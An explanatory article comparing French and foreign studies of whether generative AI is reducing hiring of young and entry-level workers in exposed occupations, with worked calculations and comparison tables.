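The other reason is that much of beginners' work is codified, meaning that someone could write down the steps, as with reconciling invoices, summarizing a report or drafting a standard letter. *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, an article on the French IT site Developpez.com, draws a related distinction between theoretical knowledge, which AI tools can replace, and the practical know-how that protects experienced employees. For example, a trainee accountant and a language model can both state the rules for recording an invoice, but a colleague with 15 years' experience also knows that one supplier always bills twice in December.

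If firms are simply pausing recruitment, 45-year-olds applying for exposed jobs should be hired less too, since their permanent contracts are at least as hard to end. If AI is taking over codified tasks, experienced applicants should be largely unaffected. The much smaller gap among older people fits the second explanation better, though both may well contribute.

Arquié did not expect seniors to remain protected. She said their jobs could be affected next if AI agents work as well as promised, and manual work later as robotics develops. Baquero noted that economists had originally expected older workers to suffer most, because employers considered them slower to adapt to new technology. American evidence suggested instead that AI was making it harder for young people to find work.

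### The case for hiring beginners

AI could also make beginners more attractive to employers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, with larger gains among the less experienced. The assistant was trained on earlier conversations, so it could pass on some of what the best agents knew. If a tool like this lets a new recruit do in two months what used to take six, the employer gets more useful work for the same salary.

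*L'IA détruit des emplois?* (2026), by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, goes further and concludes that AI creates more first jobs than it destroys. It cites a study in which firms that use AI intensively and systematically increase their workforce, including entry-level jobs. The conclusion is stronger than that finding, because heavy users of AI may already have been growing faster. The federation also represents employers, who have an interest in the conclusion.

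Whether more productive beginners lead to more hires depends largely on whether the firm can sell more. A support centre with 100 agents who each become 15% more productive needs only 87 to handle the same number of calls. It needs all 100 only if there are 15% more calls to answer. Bunel similarly said at the hearing that a manufacturer that becomes more productive can win customers from competitors abroad, but a purely domestic profession such as notaries, who draw up property deeds and wills, may have no such opportunity. One member of parliament, Olivier Fayssat, had predicted that nine out of ten notaries' clerks would disappear, since an office that needed one clerk instead of ten would not have ten times as many deeds to handle.

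Bunel also said that firms that adopted earlier forms of AI, before 2021, became more productive and so employed more people in jobs the technology did not target, but employed fewer in the jobs it did target. If generative AI has the same effect, a growing firm could hire more beginners overall while hiring fewer in accounting and administration. The Swiss and French findings could then both be true.

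Beginners may also need more help with the tools than their age suggests. Baquero warned that using AI on a phone is different from using it in a company, and likened this to earlier findings that young people were very good with smartphones but no longer knew how to use Excel. A recruit who has to learn both the job and the professional use of AI is less attractive to employers. The customer-support agents had an easier time because their employer had built the assistant into the software they already used.

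## What other French data show

The Banque de France study found a much wider hiring gap between exposed and other occupations for young recruits than for older ones. French data released about six weeks later, which cover job advertisements rather than hires, suggest that the problem extends to experienced workers. In exposed occupations, advertisements asking for several years' experience have fallen behind those in other occupations about as much as advertisements open to beginners have.

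### How AI-LERT works

The data come from AI-LERT, an indicator produced by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents (observatory of threatened and emerging jobs). Aurélien Duthoit of Coface and Axelle Arquié, who co-founded the observatory, published the results on 17 November 2026. According to Linternaute's *AI-LERT* (2026), they analysed job advertisements on France Travail's website from the first quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2026 and combined them with exposure scores from an earlier study.

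In that April 2026 study, Arquié, Duthoit and Subileau estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could technically automate. Di Michele reports that they split 923 occupations into elementary tasks. O*NET, the American database, has detailed data on the same number of occupations, so the task lists are probably American. They estimated that AI could automate an average of 16.3% of the content of work in France within two to five years.

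The scores are percentages of a job, so a ten-point difference is large. Human resources, for example, is about ten points above the average. It scores nearly 26%, according to Le Fil IA's *25 000 offres d'emploi en moins en France* (2026), a summary on a news site where AI agents write the articles.

As Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, explains, the researchers measure how each occupation's advertisements have changed since the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They then compare occupations within the same sector. An article in the newspaper Les Echos, which ИноСМИ's *Будто страна в рецессии* (2026) reproduces in Russian, gives an example from the car industry. Advertisements for maintenance technicians there have risen by 20% since ChatGPT's launch, and those for accountants by only 5%. The accountants' shortfall relative to the technicians is:

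1 − (1.05 ÷ 1.20) = 12.5%

An occupation can therefore have a shortfall even when its job advertisements are increasing. The comparison also removes the effect of anything that changes recruitment equally across a whole sector. For example, the shortfall would be the same if car makers had cut all recruitment by half.

### The overall result

According to Gibson, ten more points of exposure were associated with 12.4% lower growth in advertisements between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship before ChatGPT's release. The decline began to appear in the third quarter of 2023 and has grown since. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

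The timing varied by occupation. Le Fil IA's *Métiers exposés à l’IA* (2026) reports that developers and human resources assistants fell behind in late 2023, followed by secretaries and accountants in 2024, and that the shortfall in sales jobs grew from 2025. The European Central Bank was already cutting interest rates by then, so expensive credit is unlikely to explain the later part of the decline. A gradual spread across occupations is roughly what one would expect if firms were finding new uses for AI.

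The return to normal after the 2022 hiring boom is harder to rule out as an explanation. AI-LERT has only seven quarters of data up to its baseline, all from the recovery after the pandemic. Le Fil IA reports that job advertisements for some occupations were already changing before ChatGPT was released.

By contrast, the consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, which covers a longer period, finds broadly similar growth in job advertisements from 2018 to 2025 across four groups of French occupations, divided by exposure to AI. Advertisements in the most exposed group fell from 5.7 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, but they also fell in the other groups.

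Both results could be right. Suppose advertisements rose from 100 in 2018 to 150 in 2022 in exposed occupations, and from 100 to 130 in other occupations, then fell to 120 in both. Exposed occupations would have a 13% shortfall relative to the others when measured from 2022, but none when measured from 2018. PwC's figures are a good reason to extend AI-LERT's comparison back to 2018, but they do not refute AI-LERT's result, because PwC compares whole groups of occupations rather than jobs in the same sector.

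### The 100,000 missing advertisements

Gibson reports shortfalls of 20% to 35% in job advertisements for sales, accounting and management, human resources, IT, consultancy and research, law, and research and development. Together these come to more than 100,000 missing advertisements a year, a figure the researchers reached by annualizing the shortfall of about 25,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

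The 100,000 figure is measured against sector trends, so French employers did not necessarily publish 100,000 fewer advertisements in total. Suppose a sector used to advertise 100 jobs for accountants and 100 for technicians, and now advertises 80 and 120. Advertisements for accountants are 20 below the sector's trend, but the total has not changed. Something like this seems to have happened, as Les Echos reports that advertisements for industrial production jobs are 12% above their sector's trend.

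Exposure does not fully account for the largest shortfalls either. Human resources scores about ten points above average on exposure, so the overall relationship would predict about 12% fewer advertisements. Le Fil IA reports a shortfall of 42.8%, and even the bottom of Gibson's range is well above 12%. One likely reason is that firms that hire fewer people need fewer recruiters.

### Developers inside and outside the IT industry

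The shortfall in job advertisements for the same occupation can differ greatly between sectors. Linternaute reports that advertisements for software developers were 22% below the expected level in IT and engineering, and 40% below it elsewhere. Advertisements for IT support specialists were 1% above the expected level in IT services and 51% below it in other sectors. Linternaute suggests that firms are cutting back on work outside their main business.

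Part of the difference for developers may come from the method. If 60 of every 100 advertisements in the IT industry are for developers, a 40% fall in those advertisements reduces the industry's total from 100 to 76. Developers' advertisements are then only 21% below the industry's trend, because the trend includes their own fall. In a supermarket chain, where developers are a tiny share of recruits, the same 40% fall would appear in full. AI-LERT could understate the fall in this way if its industry trends include developers.

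That would not explain a gap as wide as the one for IT support, but outsourcing might. If a manufacturer closes its help desk and pays an IT services company to answer its employees' questions, advertisements for support staff fall in manufacturing and rise in IT services. The manufacturer may have outsourced the work because AI made the service cheaper, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Experience required

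The researchers also divided the advertisements by the experience employers asked for. For every ten points of exposure, Gibson gives a shortfall of 14% in advertisements asking for less than a year's experience and 16% in those asking for more than four years. The shortfall was 19.4% for one to two years and 14.1% for two to four. The differences between these figures are not statistically significant.

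All four figures by experience are higher than the overall 12.4%, which is odd because an average should not be lower than every one of its parts. A better explanation than the difference in dates is that the split by experience does not adjust for differences between sectors, as Le Fil IA reports. The four figures would then include the troubles of sectors with many exposed jobs, which the overall figure leaves out. They also refer to the second quarter of 2026 rather than the third, according to Linternaute, but a single quarter is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

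The four figures also don't prove that experienced applicants have fared as badly as beginners. If each had a margin of error of five percentage points, the true shortfall could be 19% for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 11% for those requiring more than four years. That would be a weaker version of the age pattern the Banque de France found.

### Why the two studies might disagree

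AI-LERT's experience categories mix people of different ages, which makes a difference between young and old harder to see. For example, a 28-year-old who started work as an accounting assistant at 20 has eight years' experience, while a 45-year-old who has just retrained as an accountant may have none.

The table shows by how much, using invented shares of young recruits. It assumes a 22.5% shortfall in hires for people in their twenties, as in the Banque de France study, and about 4% for everyone older. AI-LERT's figures are per ten points of exposure, while the Banque de France's are differences between the two ends of a ranking, so only the pattern down each column can be compared.

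| Experience required | Recruits in their twenties (invented) | Shortfall expected from the age pattern | AI-LERT's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| One to two years | 60% | 15% | 19.4% |
| Two to four years | 45% | 12% | 14.1% |
| Over four years | 20% | 8% | 16% |

On these assumptions, the shortfall for the most experienced should still be only about half that for beginners. The mismatch between age and experience may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all.

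Employers' choices among applicants could explain more. Suppose firms used to advertise 100 junior jobs and fill 70 with people in their twenties and 30 with older people. They now advertise 86. Each job attracts more applicants, so firms can be choosier, and they hire 55 people in their twenties and 31 older people. Advertisements have fallen by 14% and young people's hires by 21%, while older people's hires have risen slightly. If the same thing happened at every level of experience, both studies would be correct.

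Advertisements can also fall without any change in hiring. Firms find many experienced recruits through contacts, headhunters or LinkedIn. If they moved their advertisements for senior accountants from France Travail to LinkedIn, AI-LERT would record a shortfall even if they hired as many as before. According to Le Fil IA, the indicator uses only the advertisements that employers post directly on France Travail, which were 32.6% of those on the site in early 2026. DG Trésor warns that data on advertisements often give too much weight to skilled workers and large companies. France Travail's data may give them too little, since many firms advertise managerial jobs elsewhere.

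The studies also cover different contracts and periods. France Travail carries advertisements for fixed-term and temporary jobs as well as permanent ones. The Banque de France's records stop in March 2026, just before the quarter covered by AI-LERT's figures on experience. Hires also lag advertisements, since someone who answers an advertisement in June may not start until September. If the slowdown reached experienced applicants only in the spring of 2026, the Banque de France's data would end too early to include it. AI-LERT's figures for earlier quarters, split by experience, would show whether this happened.

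The exposure measures differ too. AI-LERT's scores count work that AI could automate, while the Banque de France also counts work that AI could only assist. Lawyers might therefore rank higher on the Banque de France's measure. If such occupations employ mostly experienced people and have kept hiring, they would narrow the gap for older recruits in the Banque de France study but affect AI-LERT's results less.

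The payroll returns behind the Banque de France study could settle most of this. If researchers can follow people from one employer to the next, they can estimate how long each has been working, then count the same permanent hires by both age and experience, using the same exposure ranking and period for both. Hires of 28-year-olds with eight years' experience would be especially informative. If these have fallen as much as hires of new graduates, employers are favouring older applicants. If they have held up, employers are avoiding inexperienced applicants, and AI-LERT's flat pattern probably has more to do with how firms advertise.

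### Young employees in computer programming

Insee's figures count people in work, so they do not depend on how firms advertise jobs. Insee's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) covers IT and information services, which include computer programming and employ 3% of private-sector staff. Employment in these services fell by 3.0% between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2025.

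People aged 15 to 29, excluding those on work-study programmes such as apprenticeships, contributed −3.8 percentage points to that change. People aged 30 to 54 contributed +1.4 points. The remaining −0.6 points came from work-study employees and people aged 55 and over.

These contributions are shares of the industry's total employment, so the number of young employees fell by much more than 3.8%. In the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 alone, it fell by 7.4%. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 14% over two years, which would mean young people had made up roughly a quarter of the industry's workforce.

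Firms could have produced these figures without dismissing anyone. With a quarter of staff aged 22 to 29 and spread evenly across those ages, about 3% of all employees turn 30 each year. If firms recruit too few young people to replace them, the younger group shrinks and the older one grows.

For the same reason, Insee's figures conflict with AI-LERT less than they seem to. The number of employees aged 30 to 54 can rise even if firms have almost stopped advertising for experienced staff. The figures also cover an industry rather than an occupation, so they include a software company's receptionists but not a bank's developers.

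Insee found a similar pattern in two other industries. In publishing, employment fell by 1.8% over the two years, and young people accounted for 1.7 percentage points of that fall. Head offices and management consultancies increased their total staff, but a drop in the number of young employees reduced that growth by 1.0 point. Weak demand is a poor explanation for this drop, because these firms were still growing.

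Insee's economists do not attribute these changes to generative AI alone, because job growth was slowing across France and the industries may be in a temporary downturn. *Le marché du travail à l'épreuve* (2026), from OFCE, an economic research institute at Sciences Po, reports that France added 275,000 jobs in 2023, 170,000 in 2024 and only 16,000 in 2025. But Insee also notes that activity in the exposed industries held up and that their workforces had grown steadily for 20 years, which makes the downturn look sudden.

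### The Treasury's assessment

In June 2026, after Insee's analysis but before the other two studies, DG Trésor concluded that nobody could yet determine AI's total effect on employment. The effect is hard to determine because little time has passed since ChatGPT's release, firms make only modest use of AI, and AI can both eliminate jobs by replacing people and create them by making work cheaper.

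Some of the new jobs may be in occupations very different from the exposed ones. If AI lets an accounting firm do without a trainee and cut its fees, a client restaurant might use the savings to hire a cook. The lost trainee position would show up in the Banque de France's exposure gap and perhaps in AI-LERT, but counting accountants' hires would not link the cook's job to AI. The two later studies therefore add evidence about exposed occupations but do not overturn the Treasury's conclusion about the total.

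DG Trésor also shows how much results can depend on the measure of exposure. It cites an American analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used five measures of exposure to compare unemployment among the most exposed workers with unemployment among everyone else. Only two measures showed a statistically significant relative increase in unemployment among the most exposed, of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

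Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 in France rose from 19.1% to 21.1% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but this does not clearly show an effect of generative AI either. The Treasury's economists point out that young people usually suffer more in a downturn, partly because so many of them are on fixed-term contracts.

### Training and support for workers

The Treasury's economists recommend training and career support for workers whose jobs AI puts at risk. They want these policies to identify the people who will find retraining hardest and the skills that will help workers benefit from AI. They cite Bocquet's simulations of the widespread adoption of robots in France, in which delays in moving workers to new jobs reduce the economic benefits by 40%.

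DG Trésor names two existing programmes. "Future Skills and Jobs", part of the France 2030 investment plan, has adapted training to the technology industry's needs. Osez l'IA ("Dare to Try AI"), which the government launched in 2025, aims to train 15 million professionals by 2030, a number equal to more than half of France's employees. It also includes support for businesses and an AI academy.

These measures mostly suit people who already have a job, but the French data suggest that the more immediate problem is getting one. Retraining a 45-year-old accountant does not create an opening for a graduate. Training in AI could make a beginner more useful to an employer, but it won't help much if the firm has decided not to replace the last person who left. The Treasury's economists do recognize that if firms train too few juniors now, they may later lack people for senior jobs.

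They also want French firms to adopt AI faster, because falling behind foreign competitors could lead to job losses too. They cite OECD figures showing that 18% of French firms used AI in 2025, compared with a European average of 20%, although the French share had risen faster, by eight points in a year compared with six. If AI is already reducing the hiring of beginners, faster adoption could make first jobs scarcer for several years, even if it eventually protects overall employment.

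## What studies in other countries show

Much of the foreign research on young workers and AI follows the design of one American study. In August 2025, three economists at Stanford University used payroll records to compare young people's employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found a gap. Researchers have since repeated the comparison in Sweden, Finland and Norway, and a team in Denmark also identified which employers had adopted chatbots. The results range from a large gap to none.

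### The American payroll study

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people full time. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could greatly speed up.

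Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall in the exposed occupations is therefore:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. As in France, the problem is mostly limited to young workers.

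The 19% looks similar to the French shortfall of 22.5%, but it counts employees, whereas the French figure counts hires. Firms must have hired too few young people for a long time for the number of young employees to fall 19% behind.

A cut in hiring shows up sooner in the headcount of a narrow age group. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so almost everyone now in that group has entered it since. The French group, aged 21 to 29, takes nine years to turn over, so the same cut would take longer to show up fully in its headcount.

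The study's headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%, which exaggerates how fast the shortfall has grown. The 13% in the first version and the 16% that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that November came from a statistical model that compared occupations within the same firm, while the 19% is the simple comparison above. By that simple measure, the shortfall grew by four points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025.

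The gap came from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that departure rates fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Like the fall in French contract endings, this suggests fewer openings rather than mass dismissals.

The American researchers could also separate two uses of AI that the French exposure score combines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies samples of its users' conversations by whether people hand the software a whole task or work through the task with it. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the software.

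### Weaknesses in the American result

The gap barely changes when the researchers exclude computer occupations or adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it shrinks only a little when they adjust for remote work.

Adjusting for education makes much more difference. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

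It is hard to know which estimate to prefer. The adjustment rightly removes a rival explanation if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared for work, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at exactly what students learn at university. The two groups also overlap very little, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. The best evidence that education doesn't fully explain the result comes from occupations that employ few graduates, where young people in the most exposed jobs also lost ground.

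Another objection is that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT was released, as Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline had already begun. They find that young people's employment in these occupations pulled ahead by about 13 points during the pandemic and has since fallen back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterwards.

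That calculation would be very useful in France, where the end of the 2022 hiring boom is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation. If French hires in exposed occupations had also returned to their usual level by November 2022, the end of the boom could explain little of what followed.

The American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau, provides the result that is hardest to explain away. It shows the most exposed young workers falling only 2.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with a plausible range from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead. The ADP records show a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The 19% figure may describe those firms well, but it is a poor estimate for the United States as a whole.

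### Résumés and a household survey

Two other American studies also point to slower hiring. One is Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), the comparison of AI adopters with other firms mentioned earlier, which used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Junior employment at the adopters fell by 9% to 10% relative to the other firms, according to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026). The fall came from slower hiring rather than layoffs.

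"Junior" here refers to rank, so a 45-year-old starting a new career can count. The main weakness is that the researchers identify adopters by their job advertisements for AI staff. A firm whose employees all use ChatGPT but that has never advertised for an AI specialist counts as a non-adopter.

Anthropic published a study in March 2026 using the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. It compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a job in the unexposed occupations, and this share has not changed. The share starting a job in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release, a fall that is barely statistically significant. There is no such fall among workers over 25.

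This measures hiring, so it is more comparable to the French figure than the payroll study's count of employees is. But it is less reliable than that count, because people who answer a survey twice may describe the same job differently and appear to have changed jobs. It also does not show what happened to those who were not hired. They may have stayed in an old job, found a different one or gone back to university.

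Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, though it estimates that it could only have detected a difference of about one percentage point or more. This result is compatible with slower hiring, because the survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. A graduate who has spent a year looking for a first job in accounting has no last job, and so does not count as an unemployed accountant.

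### Sweden, Finland and Norway

The Nordic countries keep registers of nearly everyone in paid work, so studies that use them avoid the problem of ADP's unusual clients. The results still differ between neighbouring countries.

In Sweden, *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) compared occupations within the same employer up to June 2025. By the first half of that year, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to the others. It had fallen 4.9% for those aged 26 to 30 and risen 1.3% for workers over 50. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the fall for the youngest group was about 1%, because most of it came in 2024 and 2025.

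The main results of the Swedish study count people in work, although its subtitle mentions hiring, so they don't show whether fewer young people joined or more left. This matters in Sweden because the law encourages employers who cut jobs to dismiss their newest recruits first. Before ChatGPT, employment of young people in exposed occupations was rising relative to other occupations, so a continuation of that trend would not have produced the later fall.

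Lodefalk and colleagues also examined 4.6 million job advertisements. Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, which helps to separate the effects of the two events. After the rate rise, advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to the rest. After ChatGPT, they fell by about another 6%, which was not statistically significant. In France, by contrast, AI-LERT's gap in advertisements began to open in the third quarter of 2023. The Swedish timing is somewhat uncertain, because with a different exposure measure more of the fall comes after ChatGPT.

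Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the Stanford analysis in Finland with private-sector records up to September 2025 and found no gap linked to AI. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 fell slightly after 2022, but by similar amounts in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Within firms, young people's employment in exposed occupations, if anything, grew.

The Finnish result conflicts more with the American result than with the French one, because the Finnish study counts employees, and that count would barely change if hires and departures fell by similar amounts. Any effect may also have come later in Finland, where only 20% of employees used generative AI at work in 2024, though 37% did in 2025.

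A Norwegian study is a tougher test of the French finding because it counts new hires as well as employment. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) used private-sector records up to February 2026, almost the same end date as the French data. Among people aged 21 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 2% relative to the least exposed fifth. New hires fell about 4%, but neither change is statistically significant.

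The margin of error on hires is wide. The published estimate is −0.042 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.0845, so the 95% range is:

−0.042 ± 1.96 × 0.0845, or roughly −19% to +13%

The French shortfall of 22.5% lies just outside that range, but it is the gap at the end of the period, while the Norwegian figure is an average over more than three years. If the French gap opened steadily, its average would be about 12%, well inside the Norwegian range. Norway could therefore have had a gap like the French one that would not show up in these data.

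The employment estimate is more precise, with a range of about −2% to +7%, so a shortfall as large as the American one of 19% seems not to have occurred. A Microsoft report ranked Norway third in the world for the share of people using AI, so low use is a poor explanation for the difference. A better reason for caution is that the exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different trends before ChatGPT, which makes any later gap, or lack of one, harder to interpret.

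Hernæs and Kostøl also show that a few selected occupations can give a misleading picture. The number of Norwegian software developers aged 21 to 30 fell rapidly after late 2022, in line with the pattern in the United States, but Norway's exposed occupations as a whole did not follow that pattern.

The Swedish team measured exposure differently from the other two, which may explain some of the disagreement. Its index ranks statisticians, physicists and chemical engineers among the most exposed, while the largest occupations in Norway's most exposed group include office clerks and sales representatives. Applying the Swedish index to the Norwegian data would show how much of the difference between the countries comes from the ranking.

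### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

All three of those studies infer AI's influence from the kind of work people do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked workers in Denmark whether their employers encouraged them to use chatbots. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and jobs up to December 2024.

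Two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed no differently for workers who used chatbots than for other workers. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed differently either. Most users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbots' output.

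In Denmark, early-career employment fell in several occupations exposed to AI, including software development and customer support. But the fall was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. Changes in hires and departures also did not differ between the two groups.

Humlum and Vestergaard calculate how much of the fall adoption could explain. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about a third of a percentage point in the share of young staff there. At most, then, adoption reduced the overall share by:

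0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The share actually fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from around 8%, so adoption could account for no more than about a quarter of the fall.

The Danish research comes close to the comparison that would be most informative in France, between young people's hires at firms that use AI intensively and at similar firms that don't. It is also the best evidence that a gap between occupations can open for reasons other than employers' use of AI. Danish jobs exposed to AI declined after 2022, and a reader who saw only the occupational figures might well have blamed chatbots.

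The Danish result also has limits. The data end in December 2024, before the American gap reached its present size and before much of the Swedish fall. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work even where employers did nothing to promote them. Humlum and Vestergaard also mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the fall, alongside the state of the economy. Their comparison would count a firm that froze hiring before adopting any AI as a non-adopter.

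### Results by country

Less detailed evidence from Ireland and Britain tends to support the French finding. Gizmodo reports on an Irish government study which found that employment in the technology sector fell by more than 20% among people aged 15 to 29 and grew by 12% among those aged 30 to 59. Insee's figures for French programming firms show a similar pattern, and both sets of figures cover an industry rather than an occupation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI, cites a British study which found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff.

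The table compares the main studies. The French row gives the relative shortfall in hires. "Exposed" means the most exposed occupations in each study's own ranking.

| Country and study | Data | Ages | Outcome | Result for exposed or adopting group | Hires or departures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Bergeaud and colleagues | Workforce records to March 2026 | 21–29 | Permanent hires | 22.5% shortfall | Both fell |
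| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls to June 2026 | 22–25 | Employees | 19% shortfall | Hires |
| United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger | Résumés, 2015–2025 | Junior staff | Employees at adopting firms | 9–10% shortfall | Hires |
| United States, Anthropic | Household survey | 22–25 | Job starts | 14% fall, barely significant | Hires only measured |
| Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues | Registers to June 2025 | 22–25 | Employees | 5.5% shortfall | Not separated |
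| Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Register to September 2025 | 22–30 | Employees | No gap | Not separated |
| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | Register to February 2026 | 21–30 | Employees and hires | No detectable gap | No clear change in hires |
| Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey and registers to December 2024 | Early career | Share of staff at adopting workplaces | No difference | No difference in either |

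### Employment protection

French law makes permanent employees costly to dismiss, which gives employers a reason to respond to AI by hiring less. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to take on an assistant, waiting a year cost €5,000, and it was the better choice once the chance of AI taking over the work exceeded 20%. That threshold depends on *L*, the training and dismissal costs in euros if AI does take over:

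5,000 ÷ (5,000 + *L*)

The example assumed a loss of €20,000. If dismissal were easier and the firm lost only €5,000, it would hire unless the risk exceeded 50%. Stricter protection therefore makes a firm stop hiring at a lower level of risk.

Some international evidence supports this. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes research by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. The fall was larger in countries with stricter employment protection, and the researchers suggest the same reason, that firms hesitate to hire people they may struggle to dismiss. However, countries with strict protection differ from others in many other ways, and hires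 may not have fallen by as much as advertisements.

Employment protection can't be the only reason firms cut staff by hiring less, because American firms have done the same with far fewer restrictions on dismissal. Leaving vacancies unfilled is the cheapest way to shrink in any country, as long as enough people leave anyway. Protection matters more when firms need larger cuts. If 15 of a firm's 100 employees leave each year and AI lets it manage with 70, an American employer might lay off 15 people at once, while a French one would have more reason to stop hiring for two years.

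The Nordic results don't closely track the strength of employment protection either. Norway protects employees strongly but shows no detectable gap, while Denmark, where employers can hire and fire easily, saw early-career employment fall in several exposed occupations. At most, protection affects how employers respond once they want fewer people, not whether they want fewer.

Strong job protection also affects employees. In France, someone who moves to a new permanent job usually starts another trial period and loses the seniority that would raise their redundancy pay. Staying looks safer when vacancies are scarce and people worry about AI, so strong protection may help explain why contract endings fell along with hires.
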